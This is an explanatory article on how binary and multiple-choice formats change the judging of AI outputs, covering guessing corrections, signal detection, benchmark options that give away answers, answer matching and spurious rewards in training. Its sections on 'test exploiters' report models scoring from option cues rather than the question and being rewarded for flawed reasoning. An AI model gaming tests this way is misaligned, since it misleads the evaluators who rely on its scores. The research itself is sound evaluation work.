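# How binary and multiple-choice answer formats simplify the problem of judging AI outputs

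## What a judge has to decide, and what guessing alone would score

AI developers must judge the quality of models' outputs when they rank models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), decide which outputs to reward during training, and supervise models on work the supervisors could not do themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Each of these tasks requires a judge, the person or model that decides whether an output is right or which of two outputs is better.

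Most requests to a language model call for a free-form answer, such as a diagnosis, a proof or a program. Judging such work takes time and expertise, and there may be no agreed answer to check it against. Experimenters therefore often use questions with two or a few fixed answers instead. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models act as judges with help from stronger ones, on nine tasks ranging from reading comprehension to mathematics. Where the original dataset was multiple choice, they kept the correct answer, drew one other answer at random, and asked the judge to choose between the two.

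Binary and multiple-choice formats make measurement clean, since every choice is plainly right or wrong and the score for pure guessing is known in advance. They also change what the judge has to decide. The size of that change depends on the format, and several quite different arrangements go by names like "binary" or "multiple choice".

### One question in three forms

In one question from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with up to ten options each, 14 grams of nitrogen gas at 298 K and 1 bar double in volume in an isothermal reversible expansion (one that runs infinitely slowly at constant temperature), and the test-taker must find the total change in entropy. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave the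 question without its options to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model applied the textbook formula to the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K.

With fixed answers, the model is given the question and ten options, ranging from −4.8 to 5.0 J/K and including zero, and picks one. The model taking the test does all the judging, and marking only requires comparing letters. The options can also reveal a mistake before marking. If the model calculates 2.89, the answer must be wrong because that value is not listed. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically solve the question as if it were open, then try again or go through the options one at a time if their result matches none of them.

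With a fixed verdict, the model's answer can take any form, but the judge can only mark it correct or incorrect. Software tests work this way, because a program passes or fails them however it is written. Judging is easier with a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare with the new one. If the reference answer is "0 J/K", anyone can see that 2.89 J/K does not match. Without it, the judge has to know some thermodynamics and notice the word "total".

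In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and says which is better. Suppose a second model also leaves out the surroundings and treats each nitrogen molecule as a single atom, so it uses one mole of gas instead of half a mole and gets 5.76 J/K. A judge can reasonably prefer 2.89 J/K because that answer contains one mistake rather than two, but the verdict doesn't show that the preferred answer is also wrong.

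People probably confuse the three arrangements because each ends in a choice from a short list and experimenters usually report the results as a percentage. Mixtures are also common. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge compares two candidates, as in a pairwise comparison, but both come from a fixed set in which one answer is certain to be right.

### What the format supplies

Whoever designs the question can give the judge up to five kinds of help, and they are separable.

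The most obvious simplification is ready candidates, meaning that someone has already thought up possible answers. The second is a guarantee that at least one candidate is right. The third is mutual exclusion, which means that no more than one is right, so evidence for one candidate is evidence against the others. The fourth is label balance, the share of correct and incorrect items the judge will see. In a two-option test, this is fixed at one half, regardless of the ability of the model that would otherwise have written the answers. The fifth is an answer key, which lets the experimenter score or train the judge without working out the right answer again.

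| | Picking a fixed answer | Verdict on one free-form answer | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready candidates | Two or more | One, of unknown quality | Two, of unknown quality |
| One is surely right | Yes | No | Only if the experimenter builds the pairs that way |
| At most one is right | Yes | Does not arise | No: both may be right |
| Share of correct candidates | 1 in k, with k options | Equal to the writer's accuracy | Equal to the writers' accuracy |
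| Answer key | Yes | Only with a reference answer or a test | Often only a record of somebody's preference |

The guarantee of a correct option and mutual exclusion help the judge most when they occur together, because the judge can then find the right answer by elimination. With two options, one good reason to reject either is enough, and the judge need not understand why the other is right. Debates between models over two given answers have this structure, as do contrast pairs, in which researchers complete the same question once with "Yes" and once with "No".

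Chandak and colleagues make the point formally by imagining machines that each do one task perfectly. A perfect verifier, which can tell whether any single answer is correct, can also pass every multiple-choice test by checking each option and choosing the one it approves, so picking is never harder than verifying. A perfect picker cannot necessarily verify, because it is only defined for sets that contain a right answer, and its success on those sets does not show that it would reject a wrong answer presented alone.

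Writing an answer can be harder or easier than judging one, depending on the question. If a question has exactly one correct answer, a machine that can produce it can also verify a proposed answer by comparing the two. But if many answers are correct, producing one may be easier than verifying one. For example, anyone can name two graphs with different structures by giving them different numbers of edges, but deciding whether two arbitrary graphs differ in structure can be laborious.

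Chandak and colleagues measured how far apart the tasks are for a fallible judge, which an ordering of perfect machines does not reveal. They ran Qwen models, a family of open models from Alibaba, on MMLU-Pro and on a set of hard mathematics problems. Going by multiple-choice accuracy, even models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered both. When the models had to write their own answers, the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached only about 60%, and accuracy at verifying was close to that. Part of the gap between picking and verifying is due to the scoring rule, however. A model earned credit for verifying only if it accepted the right option and separately rejected every wrong one. A judge that gave the right verdict on each option 95% of the time, with independent errors, would judge all ten options correctly on only about 60% of questions.

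### Correcting for guessing

The chance baseline is the score that guessing alone would earn. With k equally likely options it is 1/k: 50% for two options, 25% for four, 10% for ten. Between pure guessing and full knowledge, the traditional model supposes that the judge knows the answer to a share c of the questions and picks at random on the others. Expected accuracy p is then

p = c + (1 − c)/k

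and solving for c gives the chance-corrected score, on which guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 1:

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 75% thus corresponds to 0.50 with two options, 0.67 with four and 0.72 with ten. On this model, a judge that is right three times out of four on two-option questions knows the answer to only half of them.

Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring rules for examinations, trace the correction for guessing to a 1924 paper by Holzinger. They count 21 different scoring rules, with penalties for a wrong answer that range from nothing to three points. Teachers usually see the correction as R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options per question. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice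 Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of a student with 25 right and 12 wrong answers on a test with five options per question. Blind guessing produces about one right answer for every four wrong ones, so 12 wrong answers suggest 15 guesses, 3 of them lucky, and the score drops from 25 to 22. If the student answers every question, dividing this score by the number of questions gives the chance-corrected score.

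Specialists in testing have long distrusted the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". Frary shows that partial knowledge inflates the corrected score. Someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions, but can rule out one distractor (a wrong option) on each, will get about 5 right and 10 wrong. Their corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔, rather than zero. Misinformation has the opposite effect and can lower a score below the chance baseline.

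So c is a rescaled accuracy, not the share of questions that the judge could have answered unaided. Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer. In his example, examiners dictate 100 words chosen at random from a list of 1,000. A pupil who spells 85 of them correctly can probably spell about 850 of the full list. If the same test is made multiple choice, scores will rise, partly through guessing and partly because people recognise spellings that they could not have produced. The correction deals only with blind guessing. Frary says there is no theoretical basis for predicting the size of the recognition effect, so an experimenter who wants to know it has to give the test both ways. Kanzow and colleagues calculate expected scores on the assumption that the options contain no cues. Benchmarks can violate that assumption badly, as high options-only accuracy (accuracy with the question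 hidden) shows.

Verdicts on free-form answers also need a correction for guessing, though a slightly different one. Chandak and colleagues describe a judge that can assess 60% of answers and flips a coin for the rest. It agrees with the truth 80% of the time, as the formula for two options predicts. They also describe a judge that knows nothing and calls every answer correct. If the model under test is right 70% of the time, this judge agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Verdicts should therefore be compared with the score of the best constant answer, which depends on label balance and may be far above 50%. Chandak and colleagues use Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge calls answers correct and how often they are correct. The judge that approves everything then scores slightly below zero.

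### How far luck can carry a score

Correcting a score for guessing removes the average gain from luck, but not the variation in luck between runs. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each of their tasks. On 128 two-option questions, a guesser gets 64 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(128 × ½ × ½), or about 5.7 questions. In 95% of samples, the guesser's score is within roughly 11 questions of that average, or between about 41% and 59% correct.

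On the chance-corrected scale the same range runs from −0.17 to +0.17, because halving the usable scale doubles the error. A judge whose true accuracy is 75% should score between 67% and 83%, and its estimated c may be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.65. Guessers' scores vary less on ten-option questions. On 128 of them, a guesser should score between about 5% and 15%, which is within 0.06 of zero after correction.

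These ranges matter when experimenters compare methods of supervision whose results differ by a few points. Pooling results across tasks narrows the ranges. Kenton and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals over all tasks of the same type, and with five tasks, or 640 questions, the range around chance narrows to about four points on either side. Trying many variants makes a high score by luck more likely. If a team tests twenty prompts on 128 two-option questions, and none of the prompts is better than guessing, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will score above 59%.

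### Why comparing is easier than judging alone

The guessing model treats knowledge as all or nothing, but a judge reading an argument more often has a graded impression of how right it looks. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, is the standard account of decisions based on that kind of evidence. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a walker on a foggy street who has to decide from sounds and shapes whether somebody is approaching. The strength of this evidence varies from one occasion to the next, but it is higher on average when somebody is there. Researchers have since applied the theory well beyond the senses; *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) mentions lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts. For a judge of AI outputs, a correct answer is the signal and a wrong answer is the noise.

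In the simplest version, the evidence from wrong answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evidence from correct answers follows the same distribution shifted up by d′ ("d-prime"), which measures the judge's sensitivity. When d′ is 0, right and wrong answers look alike to the judge, and when d′ is 1, a typical correct answer looks better than about 84% of wrong ones.

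A judge who must say yes or no to a single answer needs a threshold. An unbiased judge puts it halfway between the two means, at d′/2. A correct answer falls above the threshold with probability Φ(d′/2), and a wrong answer falls below it with the same probability. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. At d′ = 1, the judge is right 69% of the time.

If the same judge sees two candidates, exactly one of them correct, it needs no threshold and can pick the one with the stronger evidence. The correct candidate's strength minus the other's has mean d′ and, if the two vary independently, a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The choice is right whenever this difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2). At d′ = 1 that is 76%. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) give the same figure in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* for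 observers who must say which of two intervals contained a faint pattern.

The seven extra points come from combining the guarantee with mutual exclusion, not from a more perceptive judge. Because exactly one candidate is right, any sign that B is wrong is also a sign that A is right. Without that constraint, the judge would learn nothing about A from looking at B.

Extending the calculation to more options, with the judge again taking the strongest candidate, shows how the two models of guessing part ways.

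| Task for a judge with d′ = 1 | Chance baseline | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correct or incorrect, half of them correct | 50% | 69% | 0.38 |
| Two options | 50% | 76% | 0.52 |
| Four options | 25% | 55% | 0.40 |
| Ten options | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |

If judges either knew the answer or guessed, the last column would be the same for all three multiple-choice tasks. With graded evidence, it falls by half between two options and ten, because each added distractor is another chance for a wrong answer to look good. Correcting for guessing therefore does not make scores comparable between tests with different numbers of options. Values of d′ would be comparable if the model fits.

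The evidence has to be normally distributed, with equal spread for right and wrong answers. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread a particularly doubtful assumption, and yes/no data alone cannot test it. The judge also has to be free of bias between positions. Landy reports that observers in such experiments commonly favour one interval over the other, and Lesmes and colleagues show that this inflates accuracy when the signal falls in the favoured interval. Randomising the order of the candidates keeps this bias from being mistaken for skill. The judge's errors on two answers to the same problem may also not be independent. If a hard topic or impressive vocabulary makes both answers look better than they deserve, the shared error cancels in a comparison but remains in a separate verdict. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, accuracy in the two-option task rises from 76% to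 84%. Finally, d′ depends on the wrong answers as well as the judge, so a figure measured on randomly drawn distractors may not hold for mistakes that a capable model has argued for at length.

### When most answers are wrong

The 69% accuracy for separate verdicts does not depend on how many of the answers are correct, because the unbiased threshold is equally reliable on correct and incorrect answers. But the chance that an approved answer is correct depends heavily on that share. Suppose a model is attempting hard problems and 5% of its free-form answers are correct. Of 1,000 answers, the judge approves about 35 of the 50 correct ones and about 293 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 11% of the answers it approves are correct.

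A better judge would help less than one might expect. For half of its approvals to be right at this base rate, an unbiased judge has to be correct on 95% of its verdicts, which requires a d′ of about 3.3. The same judge would score 99% in a two-option test. Half of the answers it approved in use would still be wrong, even though an experimenter who saw the 99% score would reasonably conclude that the judge was nearly perfect.

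The judge could also be stricter. Landy gives the threshold that maximises accuracy for any mixture of right and wrong answers. With 5% correct and d′ = 1, it rises from 0.5 to about 3.4. The judge then approves roughly six answers in 10,000, four of them right. Its accuracy is 95%, no more than if it rejected everything. Real judges may not find the best threshold. Landy notes that people tend to move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, and that they do badly when one of the two cases is rare, as with weapons in airport luggage.

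This difficulty does not show up in a forced choice, which cannot record that both candidates are wrong. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are correct, and the d′ = 1 judge has to pick the better of two independent answers from that model. In 90% of such pairs neither answer is right, but the judge still has to pick one. Its pick is correct in 7.5% of all pairs, whereas the same judge scores 76% when the experimenter makes sure that one candidate is right. Experimenters can allow "neither" as a verdict, but the judge then needs a threshold again, and has to set it without knowing how often "neither" will be true.

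## Benchmark questions that can be answered from the options alone

On many popular benchmarks, the options contain cues that let a test-taker beat chance without reading the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model on the options alone, and it picked the correct one far more often than guessing would.

Their explanation starts with what a model must do in each format. Every question Q has a set of correct answers, A_Q, which is usually large because people can phrase the same fact in many ways. A model that writes its own answer succeeds if the answer belongs to A_Q. Software has trouble checking that, so benchmark builders pick one correct answer, a, list it beside incorrect answers, called distractors, and count only the choice of a as correct. The model can then find a by using any property that separates it from the distractors, even one that has nothing to do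 with Q.

### A classifier that never sees the question

Chandak and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. If a benchmark had its own training questions, they trained the model on those. Otherwise, they trained it on a random half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

| Benchmark | Options-only accuracy | Chance baseline | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
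| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% | 0.66 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 39% | 25% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 41% | 10% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 34% | 10% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% | 0.46 |
| GoldenSwag (everyday common sense) | 93% | 25% | 0.91 |

On MMMU-Pro the classifier saw neither the question nor the image.

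A trained classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on how separable the options are, because a better classifier might separate them more accurately. For two options in random order, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of pairs with the correct answer first and the distribution of pairs with it second. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An accuracy of 83% therefore means that TV is at least 0.66, which is also the chance-corrected score.

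The rise from 0.19 on MMLU to 0.34 on MMLU-Pro looks odd because MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder. Its builders dropped questions that were easy for most models and had GPT-4 Turbo write extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. Extra options lower a blind guesser's score, but they lower a classifier's score much less if it has learned to recognize GPT-4 Turbo's distractors. A classifier that could discard all six added options and then do as well on the remaining four as it does on MMLU would score 39%, close to the 41% that Chandak and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because the two benchmarks contain different questions, but it suggests that the new distractors gave almost no protection against a trained classifier.

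Other benchmarks fit this account. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested models on three benchmarks with the questions hidden. Accuracy was highest on HellaSwag, the only one of the three in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the distractors. They advise benchmark builders to produce all the options in the same way, but that may not be enough. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that has a language model write the question, the correct answer and the distractors.

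The MMLU-Pro result depends on training. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) prompted 27 models with the options alone, without training them. After correction for chance, most did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. A prompted model has no examples from which to learn the patterns in the options GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

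The added distractors can also be implausible or even correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that uses language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions. It flagged implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU questions and 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, and more than one correct option in 10% and 22%, respectively. One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but "does not change" is one of the distractors, so a model can choose a correct option and still lose marks.

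### Odd ones out and other clues

TruthfulQA asks questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as "Can water be turned into wine?" In the original multiple-choice version, one option says no. The others say that water can be turned into wine, that Jesus did it, and that miracles allow it. Anyone who knows that exactly one option is correct can rule out the last two without any view on miracles, because if either were true, the plain yes would also be true. Of the two options left, the no stands out because all the others agree that water can be turned into wine.

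In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain how the flaw arose. TruthfulQA was originally meant for free-form answers, and its creators wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another to cover what models might say. Later users showed models all of these answers at once and asked them to pick one, so models could use the paraphrases as clues. Evans, Chua and Lin replaced each list with one correct and one incorrect answer, matched in length and format where possible.

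They also argue that models were probably not exploiting the flaw, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new pairs than on the old lists. If the extra options had been useful clues, capable models should have scored higher on the lists. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because guessing earns 50% on a pair and only about 20% on the old lists, so a model could use the clues and still score lower on the lists.

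The pairs also contain clues to which answer is correct. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reduced each answer to six numbers measuring its negations, hedging, length and vocabulary, but not its meaning. A simple statistical classifier using only those numbers labelled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, it ranked the correct one higher 71.5% of the time. Most of this performance comes from negation, and accuracy falls to 62.5% without the count of negative words. This makes sense for a benchmark about misconceptions, where the correct answer is often a denial.

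Namjoo and colleagues then removed pairs one at a time, starting with the one that most reinforced the pattern and refitting the classifier after each removal. With 476 of the 790 pairs left, the ranking figure was 52.8%, close to chance. This cleaning targets only the six features, and a language model may use others. Checking for those six can still catch gross errors before anyone publishes a benchmark. In HaluEval, a test of whether models recognise invented answers, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and a classifier using the same six features ranks the accurate answer higher 97% of the time.

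Some clues appear only when the options are compared. For example, an even number stands out if the other three options are odd. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues tested whether models use such comparisons. With the question hidden, four open models had, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, beaten a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The researchers then showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted m options, including the right one, it scored 1/m, the chance of picking the right one at random from those m. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 1/4 if it accepted none.

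On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, the models were less accurate when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all four, so they were probably comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time, which suggests that the style of a single option was enough to judge it. The researchers also tested for memorisation by making all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that remembered the answer's letter could succeed. Scores barely rose above the baseline, so memorisation explained little of the models' accuracy.

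### Working out the hidden question

Options can also reveal what the question was. An example in *BenchMarker* lists Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer it. Both methods give the same answer, but the second uses knowledge the question was meant to test.

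In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tested whether models can infer the missing question from the options by asking them to write the question and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC questions on which LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, had picked the right option after writing a question that the options could answer. In 42% of them, its question had the same meaning as the original. When it picked a wrong option, its question never matched the original.

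Models answer correctly from the options alone more often when they reason step by step. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was visible, and in 15 when it was hidden. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC from the options alone, a chance-corrected score of 0.41. The researchers also read 180 ARC reasoning traces from three of the models. When a model guessed at the question and then picked the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option. Models used crude cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number, more often when they answered incorrectly.

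Crude cues in the options sometimes lead a model to the right answer. One question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. Given only the options, a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, reasoning that the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. The researchers treat written reasoning traces as soft evidence because a trace may not show what decided an answer, though the traces did mention clues that the researchers had planted on purpose.

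*BenchMarker* tests this distinction by flagging a shortcut only if models pick the right option without seeing the question and also fail to guess the question from the options. Models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA's questions from the options, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. (Chandak and colleagues' classifier also scored 83%, by coincidence.) The rule probably undercounts shortcuts on TruthfulQA because many options repeat most of the question, as in "No, water cannot be turned into wine". A model can easily reconstruct the question from such an option and still choose by style. The toolkit also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so models may remember some of them.

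How much the distinction matters depends on what the score is for. If a benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of science, a model that works out the hidden question and answers it has shown some of that knowledge. If the score is meant to indicate how well a model would judge or produce free-form answers, both routes are a problem because both need a list of candidate answers that somebody else wrote.

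### When the options are statements of fact

An option can also be recognisable because it is true. A bank of 11,990 questions for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts includes one about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor changes "minor" to "various". Someone who knows the civil code can tell, without reading the question, which phrase comes from it.

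Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried to remove questions that models can answer from the options alone. He showed only the options to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, eight times in random orders and dropped every question it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% chance baseline. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% on them without seeing the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

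Ovcharov also corrected for models' tendency to favour certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, which seems above chance, but it answered A on 92% of the questions, and A is correct more often than the other letters. Its letter preference alone would produce a score of 28.7%. GPT-5.6 has almost no such preference, and it scored 26.5 points more than its choice of letters would produce. Recall of the published questions does not seem to explain the result either. Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question and asked models to reproduce it. They were no better at answering from the options alone on the questions where they could reproduce the hidden option.

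Filtering questions against one model therefore offers little protection against a stronger one, at least when the options are complete statements. Ovcharov found that the options did not give away the answers in LEXam, another set of law questions, where they only point to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii". TruthfulQA's options are often complete statements, so part of the 83% that Chandak and colleagues report may come from factual knowledge about which statement is true.

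Another solution keeps fixed options but makes the question necessary again. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several questions, so the model has to match each answer to its question rather than just recognise a true statement. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Qwen3-32B's accuracy falls from 69.5% with three questions in a pool to 63.9% with six.

### Whether models use the shortcuts when they can read the question

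A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models do this with 820 questions arranged in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, for example "the sun" and "the rain", but the correct answer to one is the wrong answer to the other. A model that ignores the question can get only half of the questions right.

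They ranked twelve models on these pairs and on the ordinary questions they had built them from. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Twelve models form 66 model pairs, and a tau of 0.88 means that only four of them changed order. No model fell sharply, so none had reached its rank mainly by ignoring the questions. The ranking of ten newer models in *BenchMarker* also stayed the same after the removal of every question with a shortcut.

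Stable rankings do not show that the scores themselves are right, since the options might help every model by a similar amount. Raman and colleagues measured that help by comparing multiple-choice accuracy, A_MC, with free-form accuracy, A_FT, on the same questions. They define exploitation as

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The term in brackets is the guessing formula from the previous section, with free-form accuracy used as the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. Under this formula, a model with 60% free-form accuracy should score 70% on four-option questions. If it scores 90%, E is 20 points.

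E was positive for nearly every model that Raman and colleagues tested. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw none. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers graded free-form answers with fixed rules that can reject a correct answer in unexpected wording. Choosing the option nearest to a calculated result accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them. Multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-form performance when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options.

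Newer models show a similar gap. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, when a language model checked the free-form answers against the key. On four-option questions, a model that could write 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 63%, which leaves roughly 19 points unexplained. Some of that must come from questions that are too vague without their options, since the researchers removed the options from all 2,576 questions that had a written answer. Memorisation seems to contribute little. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its options, but their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct.

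These findings are compatible. Balepur and Rudinger show that models read the question, and the drop in free-form accuracy shows that the options also help them answer.

### Comparing graders on the same answers

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching instead of multiple choice. The model under test sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. They compared this with other ways of grading by calculating Scott's π, the chance-adjusted measure of agreement mentioned in the previous section:

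π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of answers on which the grader agrees with the truth. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, q² + (1 − q)², where q is the average of the share of answers the grader marks correct and the share that are actually correct. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

The test used hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions whose answers are short expressions that software can check. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems in both free-form and multiple-choice formats, and its free-form results served as the ground truth.

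| How the model's work was graded | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Most likely option, with the options not shown | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Separate verdict on every option | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching against the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the reference answer | 0.98 |

A π of 0.26 means that agreement between the multiple-choice and free-form results was low. The model's free-form accuracy was about 52%, and 85% of the disagreements were questions that it got right only with options. These figures imply that the two formats disagreed on about a third of the questions, and that the model's multiple-choice accuracy was roughly 76%. Asking for a separate verdict on every option gave an accuracy of about 50%, much closer to the free-form figure, but π was still only 0.43, so this method and free-form testing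 often differed on which questions the model got right.

Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, did far better with a reference answer than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 did without one.

Chandak and colleagues found the same order on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For both, the ground truth came from people who graded the answers of four leading models. That comparison somewhat favours answer matching, because the graders also compared each answer with the reference answer. If the reference was wrong, the graders and the matching model would both be wrong. The MATH results do not depend on human graders in this way.

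The change of format also changed the models' rankings. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably, while several proprietary chat models rose. Balepur and Rudinger found almost no change in rankings, but their models chose from fixed options in both tests. Removing the clues from multiple-choice questions appears to affect rankings less than asking models to write their own answers.

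### What answer matching cannot replace

Many multiple-choice questions depend on their options. "Which of the following is true?" cannot be asked without them. Other questions do not make clear how specific the answer should be, or have several good answers, only one of which is listed. When converting questions to free-form, Chandak and colleagues kept only those that were specific enough and had a single correct answer, apart from paraphrases. This removed more than half of their MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions and raised the share of science and mathematics, so the converted benchmarks cover a different mix of subjects from the originals.

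Some tasks do not suit answer matching. A good translation or summary can differ from the reference in almost every word, and programs and proofs can be correct in unrelated ways. Chandak and colleagues suggest testing programs by running them and having judges grade other work against written criteria. They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or a list of several answers.

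Answer matching removes the answer options, and with them the guarantee that exactly one is right, but it still uses a reference answer. That works for a benchmark, whose builders know the answers. A supervisor who checks solutions to a problem nobody has solved before has no reference answer, like DeepSeek-V3 when it judged answers without one. When leading models judged answers this way on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, more than 80% of their mistakes were approvals of wrong answers.

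## Rewarding a model for picking the right option

Developers can use an answer key to train a model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a question several times, a program compares each final answer with the key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to grade the reasoning. Developers first used the method mainly for mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Multiple-choice questions make it easy to extend the method to medicine, law and other subjects with large banks of exam questions.

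The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one common way of turning rewards into training. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and answer i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right letter earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a model picks the right letter in two of eight attempts. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. A success that rests on bad reasoning still gets +1.73.

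In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answered a physics question about pictured pairs of magnets. It described the first pair as attracting, with north facing south, although the picture showed two south poles, which repel. It still chose the correct option, B.

### How flawed reasoning reaches the right option

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call this a spurious reward. They model the chance that an attempt with flawed reasoning still ends on the right option as

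P = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ (between 0 and 1) is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model favors the correct option over the distractors when it is not guessing at random. Weak distractors raise s, because a model that gets the physics wrong can still rule out an absurd option. A strong distractor is an option that a plausible mistake leads to, so it lowers s.

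If λ = 0.5, flawed reasoning on a question with ten options and weak distractors (s = 0.6) earns a reward with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5/10 = 0.35. With two options and a strong distractor (s = 0.2), the probability is the same, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5/2 = 0.35, even though the chance baseline is five times as high.

The share of rewards that go to flawed reasoning depends on how often the reasoning is flawed. Suppose sound reasoning always finds the right option and flawed reasoning finds it 35% of the time. If 40% of attempts are flawed, 19% of rewards go to flawed reasoning. On a harder question, where 90% of attempts are flawed, the figure is 76%. The reward is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where the model has the most to learn.

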